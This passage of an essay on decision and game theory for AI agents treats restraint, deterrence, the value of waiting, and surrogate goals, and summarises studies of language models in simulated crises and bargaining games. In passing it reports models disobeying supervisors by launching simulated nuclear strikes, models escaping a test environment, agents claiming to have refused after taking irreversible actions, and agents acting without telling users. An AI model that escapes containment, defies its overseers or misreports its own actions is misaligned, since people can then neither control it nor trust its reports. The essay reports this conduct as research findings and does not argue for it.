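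An agent may also disobey its instructions when they matter most. Fujimoto and Benz summarise 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues in which some of twelve newer models disobeyed their supervisors by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger. To guard against the worst responses, a principal can add a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The carrier, for example, could withhold any tool or password that would let its agent reach another company's machines. Such barriers can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026, but an agent would have to break through one before it could retaliate.

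## Stakes and irreversibility

Higher stakes alone give an agent no reason to become more restrained. The thresholds in the earlier sections depend on ratios between payoffs, so they stay the same when all the payoffs grow by the same factor. In the last section, for example, restraint was the carrier's better policy if the chance of facing a predatory counterpart was below about 65%. That threshold would be the same if every loss in the example were a thousand times larger.

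*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh et al., 2026) states the general result that if payoffs measure everything a player cares about, multiplying them all by the same positive number only changes their units. Preferences, best replies and equilibria stay the same.

Money doesn't always measure everything a player cares about. A company that could survive ten separate losses of $1 million over ten years might not survive losing $10 million at once. For such a company, multiplying every sum by ten can change the best choice, because the harm from the largest loss grows more than tenfold.

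Greater power strengthens the case for restraint only if the cost of the worst conflict grows faster than the loss from exploitation. More powerful agents can do more damage in a fight, but they can also take more from a counterpart that lets them. Suppose that only the cost of a feud with a frightened counterpart grows tenfold, from $300,000 to $3 million. Restraint is then the better policy unless the counterpart is more than 95% likely to be predatory. If instead only the losses to a predatory counterpart grow tenfold, the threshold falls to about 16%.

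### A rule for a single incident

The following rule is only an illustration, but it shows how the main quantities interact. Suppose an agent has just suffered a harmful act. Let h be the chance that the act was hostile, and let B be the value of deterring a repeat. Let q be the amount by which a response would raise the chance of a serious conflict, and let C be the cost of that conflict. Responding gains hB on average and costs qC, so the agent should hold back when

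hB < qC.

This applies the inequality from the background section to one incident. With h = 0.6 and B = 10, a response gains 6 on average. The table shows how the decision depends on C when q is 0.02.

| Cost of conflict (C) | Expected cost of responding (qC) | Better choice | Highest q at which responding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | Respond | 3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | Hold back | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | Hold back | 0.0006% |

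When a conflict would cause a loss of 200, evidence about the act can change the decision, because responding is worthwhile only if h is above 0.4. When the loss would be 1,000, even proof of hostility wouldn't justify a counter-attack, because it would gain 10 but add an expected loss of 20. A milder response might still be justified. Blocking a single account, for example, might raise the chance of conflict by only 0.1 percentage points, an expected loss of 1, so it would be worthwhile even if it deterred far less than a counter-attack.

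B and q are easy to misjudge. B should include the effect on other potential attackers who can see what the agent does. Against a predatory counterpart, q can be negative, because letting the act pass may lead to a larger clash later.

### When a conflict could cost almost everything

If a conflict would cause a loss of a million units, the agent in the example should respond only if doing so raises the chance of conflict by less than six in a million. Nobody can estimate q that precisely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. A calculated probability is suspect when it is much smaller than the chance of such a flaw.

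Suppose the agent calculates that q is one in a million, so that a response costs 1 and gains 6. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the calculation, and that the true value of q would then be one in a thousand. The overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011.

The expected loss from responding is now about 11, so the agent should hold back. More than 90% of that loss comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

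Informed people disagree widely even about the overall risk of nuclear war. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, on how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. In a crisis, q is even harder to estimate, because it is the change in such a risk that a single response would cause.

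*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the smaller the probability that should worry us. It also discusses the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could rule out almost any action by claiming that it might cause a sufficiently large disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for a disaster caused by AI are far from tiny. That reply does not help an agent deciding whether to block an account, where q may be tiny.

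The objection is also a practical problem for an agent that deals with other agents. If the warehouse's agent knows that the carrier's agent gives way to any small chance of an enormous loss, it can demand anything by threatening such a loss. The carrier's agent can best protect itself by also weighing the risks of giving way. Each payment encourages further threats and may fund a stronger attack, and the calculation behind holding back may be flawed. An enormous C is therefore a reason for restraint only if a response is more likely than a concession to lead to that conflict. If the agent cannot tell which is more likely, the size of C is not enough to decide between them.

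### The value of waiting

A war is irreversible, but an agent that holds back today can often still respond later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed how to value this difference in decisions about land, where an owner can wait a year to build on an untouched valley but cannot restore it after building.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Let A be the later benefit if the owner has built and N the later benefit if the owner has not. Both are uncertain now, and the owner will learn both before the second period. The option value of waiting is

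E[max(A, N)] − max(E[A], E[N]),

where E stands for the average over everything the owner might learn. An owner who waits can choose the better course after learning which one it is. One who decides now can only choose the course with the better average. The option value is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still do what they would have done anyway. Fisher stresses that it does not depend on a dislike of risk, and that waiting has this value only if the owner learns something in the meantime.

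The same calculation applies to the carrier. Suppose its agent could permanently wipe the warehouse machines that are copying its records. If the copying is theft, this would save the carrier $100,000. If it is a mistake, the carrier would owe $100,000 in compensation. With a 60% chance of theft, acting at once is worth $20,000 on average, so a hasty agent would act.

Now suppose the warehouse's records will settle the question tomorrow. An agent that waits will wipe the machines only if it has proof of theft, so waiting is worth 0.6 × $100,000 = $60,000. The option value is the difference between this and the value of acting now, which is $40,000. The agent should therefore wait if it expects to lose less than $40,000 to the thief overnight.

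Less reliable evidence lowers the option value, to $20,000 if the records identify both theft and mistakes correctly 80% of the time, and to zero if they do so 60% of the time. At 60%, even records that pointed to a mistake would leave a 50% chance of theft. Wiping the machines would then be no better or worse than leaving them alone, so the evidence could not improve the decision.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher's case assumes "independent learning", where information arrives with time whatever the owner decides. This assumption often fails in a dispute. A guilty counterpart can use the delay to delete its records, and some evidence appears only if the agent acts, for example by asking a question or reopening one link to see what happens. In that case, waiting alone gains nothing, and the agent should instead look for a low-risk way to find out.

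A reversible response can avoid the dilemma. If the agent blocks the suspicious account tonight and restores it tomorrow, it stops the theft without giving up the chance to learn more. Language models already distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions to some extent. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents would act on incomplete evidence. Making the action reversible led four of 13 agents to act 21 to 44 percentage points more often in one condition. But in another condition, eleven of the twelve agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted, and users are unlikely to reverse an action they don't know about.

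Many models also act when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models recognise when not to act, and 13 scored below 50%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Skill at abstaining was not closely related to skill at the tasks, so a developer can't assume that a more capable agent will be better at abstaining.

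Developers can train for caution directly. Under the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance when harm could be irreversible, on the grounds that missed opportunities usually recur while catastrophic errors can't be corrected. An agent that followed this instruction would let more thefts pass than the threshold rule recommends. The argument works only if holding back is the reversible choice, which is not the case against some counterparts.

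### When waiting is irreversible too

A counterpart can use a delay to destroy the agent's ability to respond. The OECD notes in its account of option value that benefits as well as costs may be irreversible, so an agent has to consider what it might permanently lose by waiting or by acting.

Suppose that a real thief would use the night to lock the carrier out of its own network with probability r. The carrier would then be unable to stop the theft and would lose another $300,000. Waiting for the warehouse's records is now worth

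0.6 × [(1 − r) × $100,000 − r × $300,000].

This is more than the $20,000 from acting at once if r is below about 17%. If the lockout would cost the carrier another $1.9 million instead of $300,000, r would have to be below about 3%. An agent that accepts much ordinary theft may therefore be right to react quickly to an attempt on its administrator passwords.

Nuclear planners face this problem in its most extreme form. A state whose sensors report incoming missiles can fire its own before they land, a policy known as launch on warning. Or it can ride out the apparent attack and respond once it knows what happened. Let a be the chance that the warning is real. Let W be the loss from starting a war over a false alarm, and let G be what the state would save by launching early in a real attack. Riding out the attack is better if

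aG < (1 − a)W,

so the state should launch only if a is above W/(W + G). If W is 1,000 and G is also 1,000, the threshold is 50%. If most of the state's weapons would survive the attack, launching early saves little. With G at 10, the state should launch only if it is at least 99% sure.

Sensors rarely justify that much confidence, because real attacks are much rarer than faults. If a sensor never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and real attacks come on one day in 100,000, only about 1% of its alarms are real. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and correctly treated the report as a false alarm.

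The comparison between W and G suggests investing in protections that make waiting less risky. States put missiles on submarines that an attacker can't find, so they don't have to decide within minutes whether to launch. The carrier can keep backups offline and store a spare set of administrator credentials where its network can't reach them. These measures limit what a surprise attack could achieve, and they don't threaten the warehouse company. An agent without such protection has to act faster and be more suspicious to be equally safe, so it will start more conflicts by mistake.

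Deadlines also reduce the value of waiting, because evidence that arrives after the deadline can't affect the decision. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint in Payne's simulated crises when a deadline was near.

### Theft in small slices

A counterpart that knows an agent avoids damaging fights can take what it wants a little at a time. Suppose a warehouse's agent steals goods worth 0.5 from a carrier every week. A conflict would lose the carrier 1,000, and responding to a theft adds 2 percentage points to the chance of one, an expected loss of 20. No single theft justifies a response, but after two years the carrier has lost 52.

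B, the value of deterrence, should include every later theft that the response would prevent, not just one. If a response would stop two years of thefts, B is 52. The chance that the thefts are hostile also rises as they continue, since an innocent fault rarely benefits the same party every week. The agent should therefore respond as soon as the pattern is reasonably clear, even though the latest theft is no bigger than the first.

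This correction fails when a conflict would be catastrophic. If C is a million, a response with q = 0.02 carries an expected loss of 20,000, and the thief could take almost everything the carrier owns before responding was worthwhile. An agent whose only response is dangerous will lose to this tactic, so it also needs small responses that carry very little risk, such as charging for the missing goods or delaying the next delivery. If each of these adds one in ten million to the chance of a catastrophic conflict, its expected loss is only 0.1.

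The risk of starting a conflict adds up across responses, just as losses add up across thefts. An agent that responds to a hundred separate incidents, each time with a 2% chance of starting a conflict, has an 87% chance of starting at least one. If it cuts the chance to 0.01% per response, the overall chance falls to about 1%. An agent that expects many small provocations therefore has to accept much less risk per response than one that expects to respond only once.

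A designer can also cap the agent's cumulative losses to each counterpart, much like risk capital. Losses that weaken the agent, such as stolen passwords, need a separate, stricter cap.

### Raising the stakes gradually

The party making concessions can also proceed in small steps, which can build trust. *Monk parakeets ‘test the waters’ when forming new relationships* describes a strategy from game theory called raising the stakes, in which a player starts with a minimal investment in a new partner and increases it only if the partner matches it. Vampire bats appear to do something similar. Females that did not know each other began by grooming, which takes little effort, and only later shared food.

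People also raise the stakes gradually when they cooperate. In the experiment in *The development of cooperative relationships*, participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each donation. Donations grew over successive rounds, whether the partner was a stooge who matched every donation or was free to choose. Participants also tended to match any change in their partner's donations.

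The best size for the first step is less obvious. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma twice with the same partner and varied how the stakes were split between the two rounds. Combined earnings were highest when roughly a third to two-fifths of the stakes were in the first round. Moving stakes to the second round makes it less risky to cooperate with a stranger in the first. But as in Yoder and Haynes's model of reassurance, players learn nothing about each other from a first round that is worth almost nothing.

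In some sessions, the players proposed the split themselves, and the computer picked one of the two proposals without revealing whose it was. Over time, the players moved towards the most profitable split, and they earned more with it than players whom the computer had assigned the same split. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a sensible proposal may signal that a player understands the game and intends to cooperate, but they leave the question open. If they are right, two AI agents might do better by negotiating a schedule of rising stakes than by following one that a platform imposes.

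Over a longer relationship, an agent can use past gains to cover the next risk. If each honest round earns it a tenth of what it put at risk, it can reinvest its gains and reach a thousand times its first stake in about 73 rounds. Software agents that can deal with each other every minute could do this in little more than an hour.

Speed does not make the early rounds more informative, though. *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats*, a 15-month study of captive bats, found that first encounters did not strongly predict which strangers would go on to cooperate. A counterpart can also cooperate for 73 rounds and steal in the 74th. The carrier could absorb that loss if it were limited to the round's stake. But if the last step would give the counterpart permanent control of the carrier's network, the earlier rounds are not a real test, because none of them offered a comparable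 prize. The carrier should leave that step out however well the earlier ones went.

### How language models respond to the scale of payoffs

In theory, an agent should play a Prisoner's Dilemma the same way whether its payoffs are in cents or in thousands of dollars. Han and colleagues tested whether language models do. They ran 10,000 ten-round games, in which each of five commercial models played against a copy of itself. The models had to minimise penalties, which were 0, 2, 6 and 10 in the basic version. They multiplied all four penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000 and used prompts in five languages.

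| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Pattern as penalties grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rises steeply |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rises, then levels off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | High throughout |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Falls slightly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Dips, then recovers |

All five models changed their behaviour with the stakes by more than chance would explain, and some moved in opposite directions. The average across the five varies by only 15 percentage points, which hides Grok's 64-point swing. Stakes affect people too, but usually modestly, and mostly when the sums are large relative to their income.

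The scale also changed how the models responded to instructions. Each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish in the prompt. Claude and Gemini followed the instruction at the larger scales, while Qwen and Grok did the opposite at every scale. Prompting an agent to cooperate could therefore make it less cooperative.

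The cause is unclear. Most of the change occurred at or below the basic scale, so the models may have been reacting to unfamiliar decimals rather than to the size of the stakes. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. This contradiction weakens comparisons between languages but not between scales within a language. The carrier should convert every loss into one fixed unit before its agent receives it, and test the agent in that unit.

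### Nuclear choices that change from run to run

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise states on nuclear policy. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state was in a crisis or war. The model had to choose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered each question five times, with the options in a random order.

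The share of answers that involved a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose a strike in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

Some prompts also said that the crisis endangered the state's survival, and then, in a second sentence, raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Adding the two sentences increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The changes in the other five models were not significant. The two sentences always appeared together, so it is impossible to tell whether the three models reacted to the higher stakes or to the suggestion of a strike. Higher stakes alone would not justify the change, since a nuclear war also endangers the state's survival.

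The identity of the state made a larger difference. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers were nuclear for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines, so some of the variation may be appropriate.

Inconsistent answers are more worrying when decisions are irreversible. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers.

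A principal could require several runs to agree before an agent does anything irreversible. If a model chooses a drastic response in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, five runs will all produce that response about one time in 3,000. This filters out random errors but not consistent ones. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions, and it also chose nuclear strikes most often.

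The benchmark could not measure whether models recognise the value of waiting, because none of its options let a model ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 19% of the answers about escalation, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

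### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

An agent that accepts exploitation to avoid conflict gives something up to make a disaster less likely, and it should give up more when the disaster is more likely. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models adjust their contributions in this way. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

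A fair share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2, so players who care only about their average payoff should agree to contribute nothing when the risk p is below 50% and exactly enough to meet the target when p is above 50%.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk, from 10% to certainty. In an earlier experiment under the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave about 20 units each, Grok 4.20 gave 37, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. A strong dislike of risk might explain why a model contributes its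 share to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but it doesn't explain contributions made when there was no risk.

When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate prompts which strategy had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. An agent's explanation of when exploitation is worth accepting is therefore poor evidence of how much it will accept.

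Stating the player's goal, which the original prompt had left out, helped with part of the problem. When a new prompt said that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk, but they still gave the full share at a risk of 10%. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk (about 8 units) and its full share at high risk.

An agent that contributes out of fixed habit is easy to exploit. Grok often kept contributing after the pool had reached its target, when further contributions helped nobody. As more copies of Grok joined a group, most of the other models gave less. In a group with five copies of Grok, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only about 10 units and left the rest to Grok.

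Contributing exactly the necessary amount is risky because the group can miss the target if one agent gives less. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target by contributing 2 units each in every round. Qwen3-235B did the same for nine rounds, then usually gave nothing in the last. When one copy of Qwen replaced a copy of Gemini, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games and typically fell 2 units short in the others. Groups of Claude Haiku could still reach the target with a Qwen copy because each Haiku copy gave, on average, about one unit more than its share.

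## Promising retaliation, carrying it out, and making conflict less costly

An agent's policy can influence its counterparts before anyone has done any harm. If the warehouse company expects the carrier's agent to retaliate for an attack, it may never attack, and the carrier never has to retaliate. But if the threat fails, the carrier has already suffered the attack, and retaliating may only add to its losses.

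Suppose an attack on the carrier's network would cost the carrier $1 million, and the chance of one this year is 10%. The carrier could give its agent the means to cripple the warehouse company's network in response, and make sure the company knows. Retaliating would cost the carrier another $2 million in lawsuits and lost trade, and it would not deter anyone else, because nobody else is watching. But the threat of retaliation lowers the chance of an attack to 1%, so the carrier's expected loss falls from $100,000 to $30,000 (1% of $3 million). The carrier is better off with an agent that would retaliate, even though actually retaliating would raise its loss from $1 million to $3 million. Philosophers call this the paradox of deterrence.

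### Kavka's argument

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, set out the moral version of the problem. His example is a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to answer it with one of its own, which would kill millions of innocent people. He calls this a Special Deterrent Situation, in which a defender correctly believes that:

- It probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
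- That intention would very probably prevent the attack.
- The attack and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would not do much more than the attack.
- If the attack came, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka adds one moral premise, that when the stakes are very high, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences. He limits it to preventing disasters that involve serious injustice, and to choices that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. With those limits, even people who think some acts are always wrong can accept it.

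The fourth condition makes retaliation wrong. The other three, together with the premise, make it right to form the intention to retaliate. So it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. Most people believe the opposite, because an intention usually has no important effects except through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention mainly affects someone else, and if it works, the act never happens.

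Kavka also concludes that a rational and morally good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate, because it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. He infers that such a defender may be right to corrupt itself, by setting out to become someone who would retaliate, and that a defender who is already vengeful may be wrong to reform.

Kavka acknowledges that someone who thinks only will and character matter morally can reject the premise. He also concedes that bluffing will usually be a promising alternative, which means few real situations meet his first condition.

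### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating would be rational. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. A rational agent adopts whatever policy best serves its aims, which in this case is a policy of retaliation. An agent cannot rationally intend an irrational act. Since intending to retaliate is rational, retaliating must be rational too, even though carrying it out makes things worse.

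Mark Vorobej objects that the best policy changes once the attack has happened. Gauthier could answer that the agent allowed for this possibility when it chose its policy. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing, because deterrence was still possible when the agent chose its policy but is no longer possible after the attack. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour likewise hold that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if some earlier commitment guarantees that the agent will carry out its threats.

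The philosopher David Lewis rejected the link between the two verdicts in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. On this view, the carrier should deploy the retaliating agent but also hope that something stops it from retaliating.

Gauthier later withdrew his argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he proposes that carrying out a commitment is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if it had made no commitment. Promises of help can meet this condition. For example, a farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own is better off after keeping his word than if he had made no promise. Threats normally fail the condition, as when the farmer threatens to let a shared lane decay unless the neighbour helps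 maintain it. If the neighbour refuses, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer with a ruined lane that he would rather have maintained alone.

A policy of making threats can pass Gauthier's test even when a single threat would fail it. The carrier's threat prevents an average of $90,000 in attack losses a year, and carrying it out once would cost $2 million. By that test, the agent could rationally retaliate if the carrier expected the policy to run for more than about 22 years in total. If carrying out a threat would destroy the carrier, no policy could make up for the loss, so Gauthier concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat.

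Lewis also doubted that nuclear deterrence was a real case of the paradox. After an attack, no commander could know that there was nothing left to protect, and a counter-attack might still disarm the enemy or stop the war. A commander who intended to retaliate only if it would serve a purpose would deter the enemy well enough, because even that retaliation would be dreadful. This is the most attractive position for the designer of an AI agent because it removes the need for useless retaliation, but it works only if the useful responses are frightening enough to deter an attacker. The carrier's useful responses are to cut the link, recover its data and sue, which may not deter a thief abroad.

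### Building the threat into an AI agent

A person who wants to deter an attack has to become willing to retaliate, and Kavka doubted that a good person could do this. He noted that a defender might hand control to "machines programmed to retaliate automatically". Similarly, a company can train or program an agent to retaliate. The company then has to decide which agent to deploy, and deploying one that would retaliate can be worthwhile even if the retaliation itself achieves nothing. The company is still morally responsible for building something that would do wrong.

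MacIntosh's own solution is to change what the agent wants. He argues that an agent should adopt different aims if having them would serve its present ones, and that retaliating is then rational by its new aims. Training could directly make an agent value retaliation for its own sake. But the agent might then act on that preference where nobody needs deterring, and a developer who later removed the preference would also remove the deterrent.

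If counterparts can inspect an agent or run a copy of it through thousands of tests, bluffing will often fail. Kavka thought his first condition was rarely met, but it would then be met much more often. Inspection would also weaken Lewis's solution, which relies partly on the enemy's fear that an angry defender might do worse than it intends. A counterpart that could see exactly which responses the agent had ruled out wouldn't have that fear. But inspection would also let a frightened counterpart verify that the agent won't strike first.

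This kind of inspection is still crude. Many current models respond differently to the same crisis on different runs, so a counterpart that tests a model can only roughly estimate how often that model would retaliate.

Errors reduce the value of a built-in threat. The carrier's threat saves it $70,000 a year on average, and retaliating by mistake would cost it $2 million. If the chance of mistaken retaliation is above 3.5% a year, the carrier is better off without the threat. It could have a manager approve each response, which would catch some mistakes. But after a real attack, the manager would have a strong reason to cancel the response, and the warehouse company knows that. Requiring approval therefore weakens the deterrent unless the manager can cancel only for specific reasons, such as evidence that the attack never took place.

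### When both sides commit first

The warehouse company can also build an agent that never backs down. The game of Chicken, named after a contest between two drivers heading straight for each other, shows what can happen if both companies build one. Daring means insisting on one's own terms, and swerving means giving way. The payoffs, with the carrier's first, come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

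| | Warehouse dares | Warehouse swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Carrier swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the carrier's agent irrevocably commits to daring and the warehouse's agent sees this in time, the warehouse's agent does best to swerve, and the carrier gets 5. The warehouse's agent has the same reason to commit first. If each commits before learning what the other has done, both get −9.

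Let x be the chance that the counterpart has already committed without the agent knowing. Committing is worth 5 − 14x on average. An agent that waits will swerve whatever it then sees. If two waiting agents both swerve, waiting is worth 3 − 2x on average, so committing is better when x is below 1/6. Suppose both agents estimate x at 10%. Both will commit and are certain to collide, although each put the chance of a collision at only 10%. Two copies of the same model would probably make the same estimate, so they are especially likely to make this mistake unless they allow for their similarity.

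The firm agent is the exploitable one in this game. Because it is committed to daring, it can end up with −9, which is 10 points below its guaranteed payoff of 1. An agent that always swerves gets at least 1, so its exploitability is zero, but it gets an unfair share against firm counterparts, which take 5 and leave it 1.

Gauthier suggests that the rational response to threats may be a policy of resisting them. If counterparts can see that an agent never gives in, they gain nothing by threatening it. But they have to learn of this policy before they make their own commitments, and two agents that each treat the other's firmness as a threat to resist will end up in conflict. An agent should therefore avoid irrevocable commitments until it has checked what its counterpart has already committed to. It will sometimes get 1 instead of 5 because its counterpart committed first, but it will avoid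 the −9 from conflict.

### Why capable agents still fight

Incompatible commitments are one of several reasons agents that reason well may fight when both would prefer a settlement. Tolerating more exploitation helps with some of these causes more than others.

Private information is one cause of conflict. Suppose the carrier and the warehouse company dispute $100,000, and a fight would waste $20,000 of it. A strong warehouse company would get $60,000 from a fight and a weak one would get $30,000, but only the company knows whether it is strong. The carrier makes a single offer, and the company rejects it if it would get more by fighting.

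| Carrier's offer | Carrier keeps if company is weak | Carrier keeps if company is strong |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $70,000 | $20,000, after a fight |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If each kind is equally likely, the low offer leaves the carrier with $45,000 on average and the high one with $40,000. A carrier that only wants the most money makes the low offer and has a 50% chance of a fight. The high offer would avoid the fight but leave the carrier with $5,000 less on average. It would also let some companies exploit the carrier, since a weak company would get twice what it could have won.

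Disclosure could achieve the same result for less. If the company could prove its strength, the carrier would keep $55,000 on average and never fight. But a weak company would rather hide its weakness, and a strong one may fear that the carrier will use its secrets against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies agents that can read each other's commitments and reveal private information conditionally. For example, the company's agent might reveal its plans only to an agent that had committed not to take advantage of them.

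Commitment problems arise when one side can't make a believable promise about the future. Suppose the warehouse company will soon be strong enough to take $600,000 from the carrier. The carrier could prevent this by fighting now, but it would lose $400,000. If the company can't bind itself not to use its strength, the carrier is tempted to attack first. A carrier willing to accept the extra $200,000 loss would keep the peace. But if the company fears the carrier's growing strength, it needs evidence that the carrier's agent will remain restrained after becoming stronger, which the carrier's tolerance of theft doesn't provide.

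Tolerance does not help when a counterpart wants conflict for its own sake. An agent that values others' losses may prefer a fight to any settlement, and concessions only give it more to destroy. Developers can accidentally create such preferences if they reward agents for beating each other instead of for their own results. Changing that training is a better remedy than asking other agents to be more tolerant.

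### Giving threats a harmless target

When agents misjudge each other, some threats will fail and the threatener will carry them out. A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm when that happens. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year. That post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests that an agent adopt an additional, "meaningless" goal, in the hope that threats will target it instead of what the agent originally cared about.

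Suppose the warehouse's agent demands $20,000 and threatens to delete shipping records worth $100,000 to the carrier. Deleting them would leave the warehouse company with $10,000 in legal costs. The carrier gives its agent a surrogate goal of preventing the warehouse company from burning $10,000 of its own money. The carrier's agent treats the burning as seriously as the loss of the records and is just as willing to pay to prevent it. The table lists payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the carrier's first.

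| Outcome | Threat to delete the records | Threat to burn money, as the agents weigh it | Threat to burn money, as it affects the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Carrier pays | −20, 20 | −20, 20 | −20, 20 |
| Carrier refuses and the company carries out the threat | −100, −10 | −100, −10 | 0, −10 |

The agents weigh the same numbers in either case, so their bargaining positions stay the same. The warehouse company does as well as before in every outcome, but when a threat fails, the carrier loses nothing instead of $100,000. If that happens in one year out of twenty, the carrier saves $5,000 a year on average. It still makes as many payments as before, because the surrogate goal does not make it better at resisting threats.

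The company has to believe that the carrier's agent will pay to stop it from burning money. That is hard to believe, because the carrier loses nothing if the money burns, so it could install the goal for show and then refuse to pay. The carrier therefore has to commit credibly to giving in over something it doesn't care about, just as a deterrer has to commit credibly to useless retaliation. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to give such a goal to agents built on language models, and also uses burning money as its example.

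The surrogate goal and the real target must also be equally attractive to the threatener. A threat is profitable if the chance of refusal, r, satisfies 20(1 − r) > cr, where c is the threatener's loss from carrying it out, in thousands of dollars. At c = 10, threats are profitable only if the agent refuses less than two-thirds of them. If the company could threaten the surrogate goal by burning just $1,000, threats would be profitable unless the agent refused more than 95%. An agent that refuses 80% would have deterred threats before adopting the surrogate goal, but would now attract them. If burning the money costs the company more than deleting the records, it will keep threatening the records.

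Private information makes this balance hard to strike. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that knows better than its target how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties. Deleting records might cost one company $50,000 and another $2,000, so no single surrogate goal would suit both.

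### Improving every outcome without agreeing on one

Surrogate goals are one form of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, and at least one better off, however the players would have played it. Players can therefore accept the change without agreeing on what would otherwise have happened. By contrast, players in Chicken could commit to tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 3 to each. But a player who thinks the other will swerve anyway expects 5 without the toss and will refuse.

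Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct an improvement that such a player could accept. They give the second player, here the warehouse's agent, the extra option of conceding, which yields 8 for the carrier and 0 for the warehouse company whatever the carrier's agent does. The warehouse's agent would never concede on its own, because it always gets more by swerving. Before playing, the two agents make a binding agreement that each will secretly write down "dare" or "swerve", and that the pair of words will determine what they actually do.

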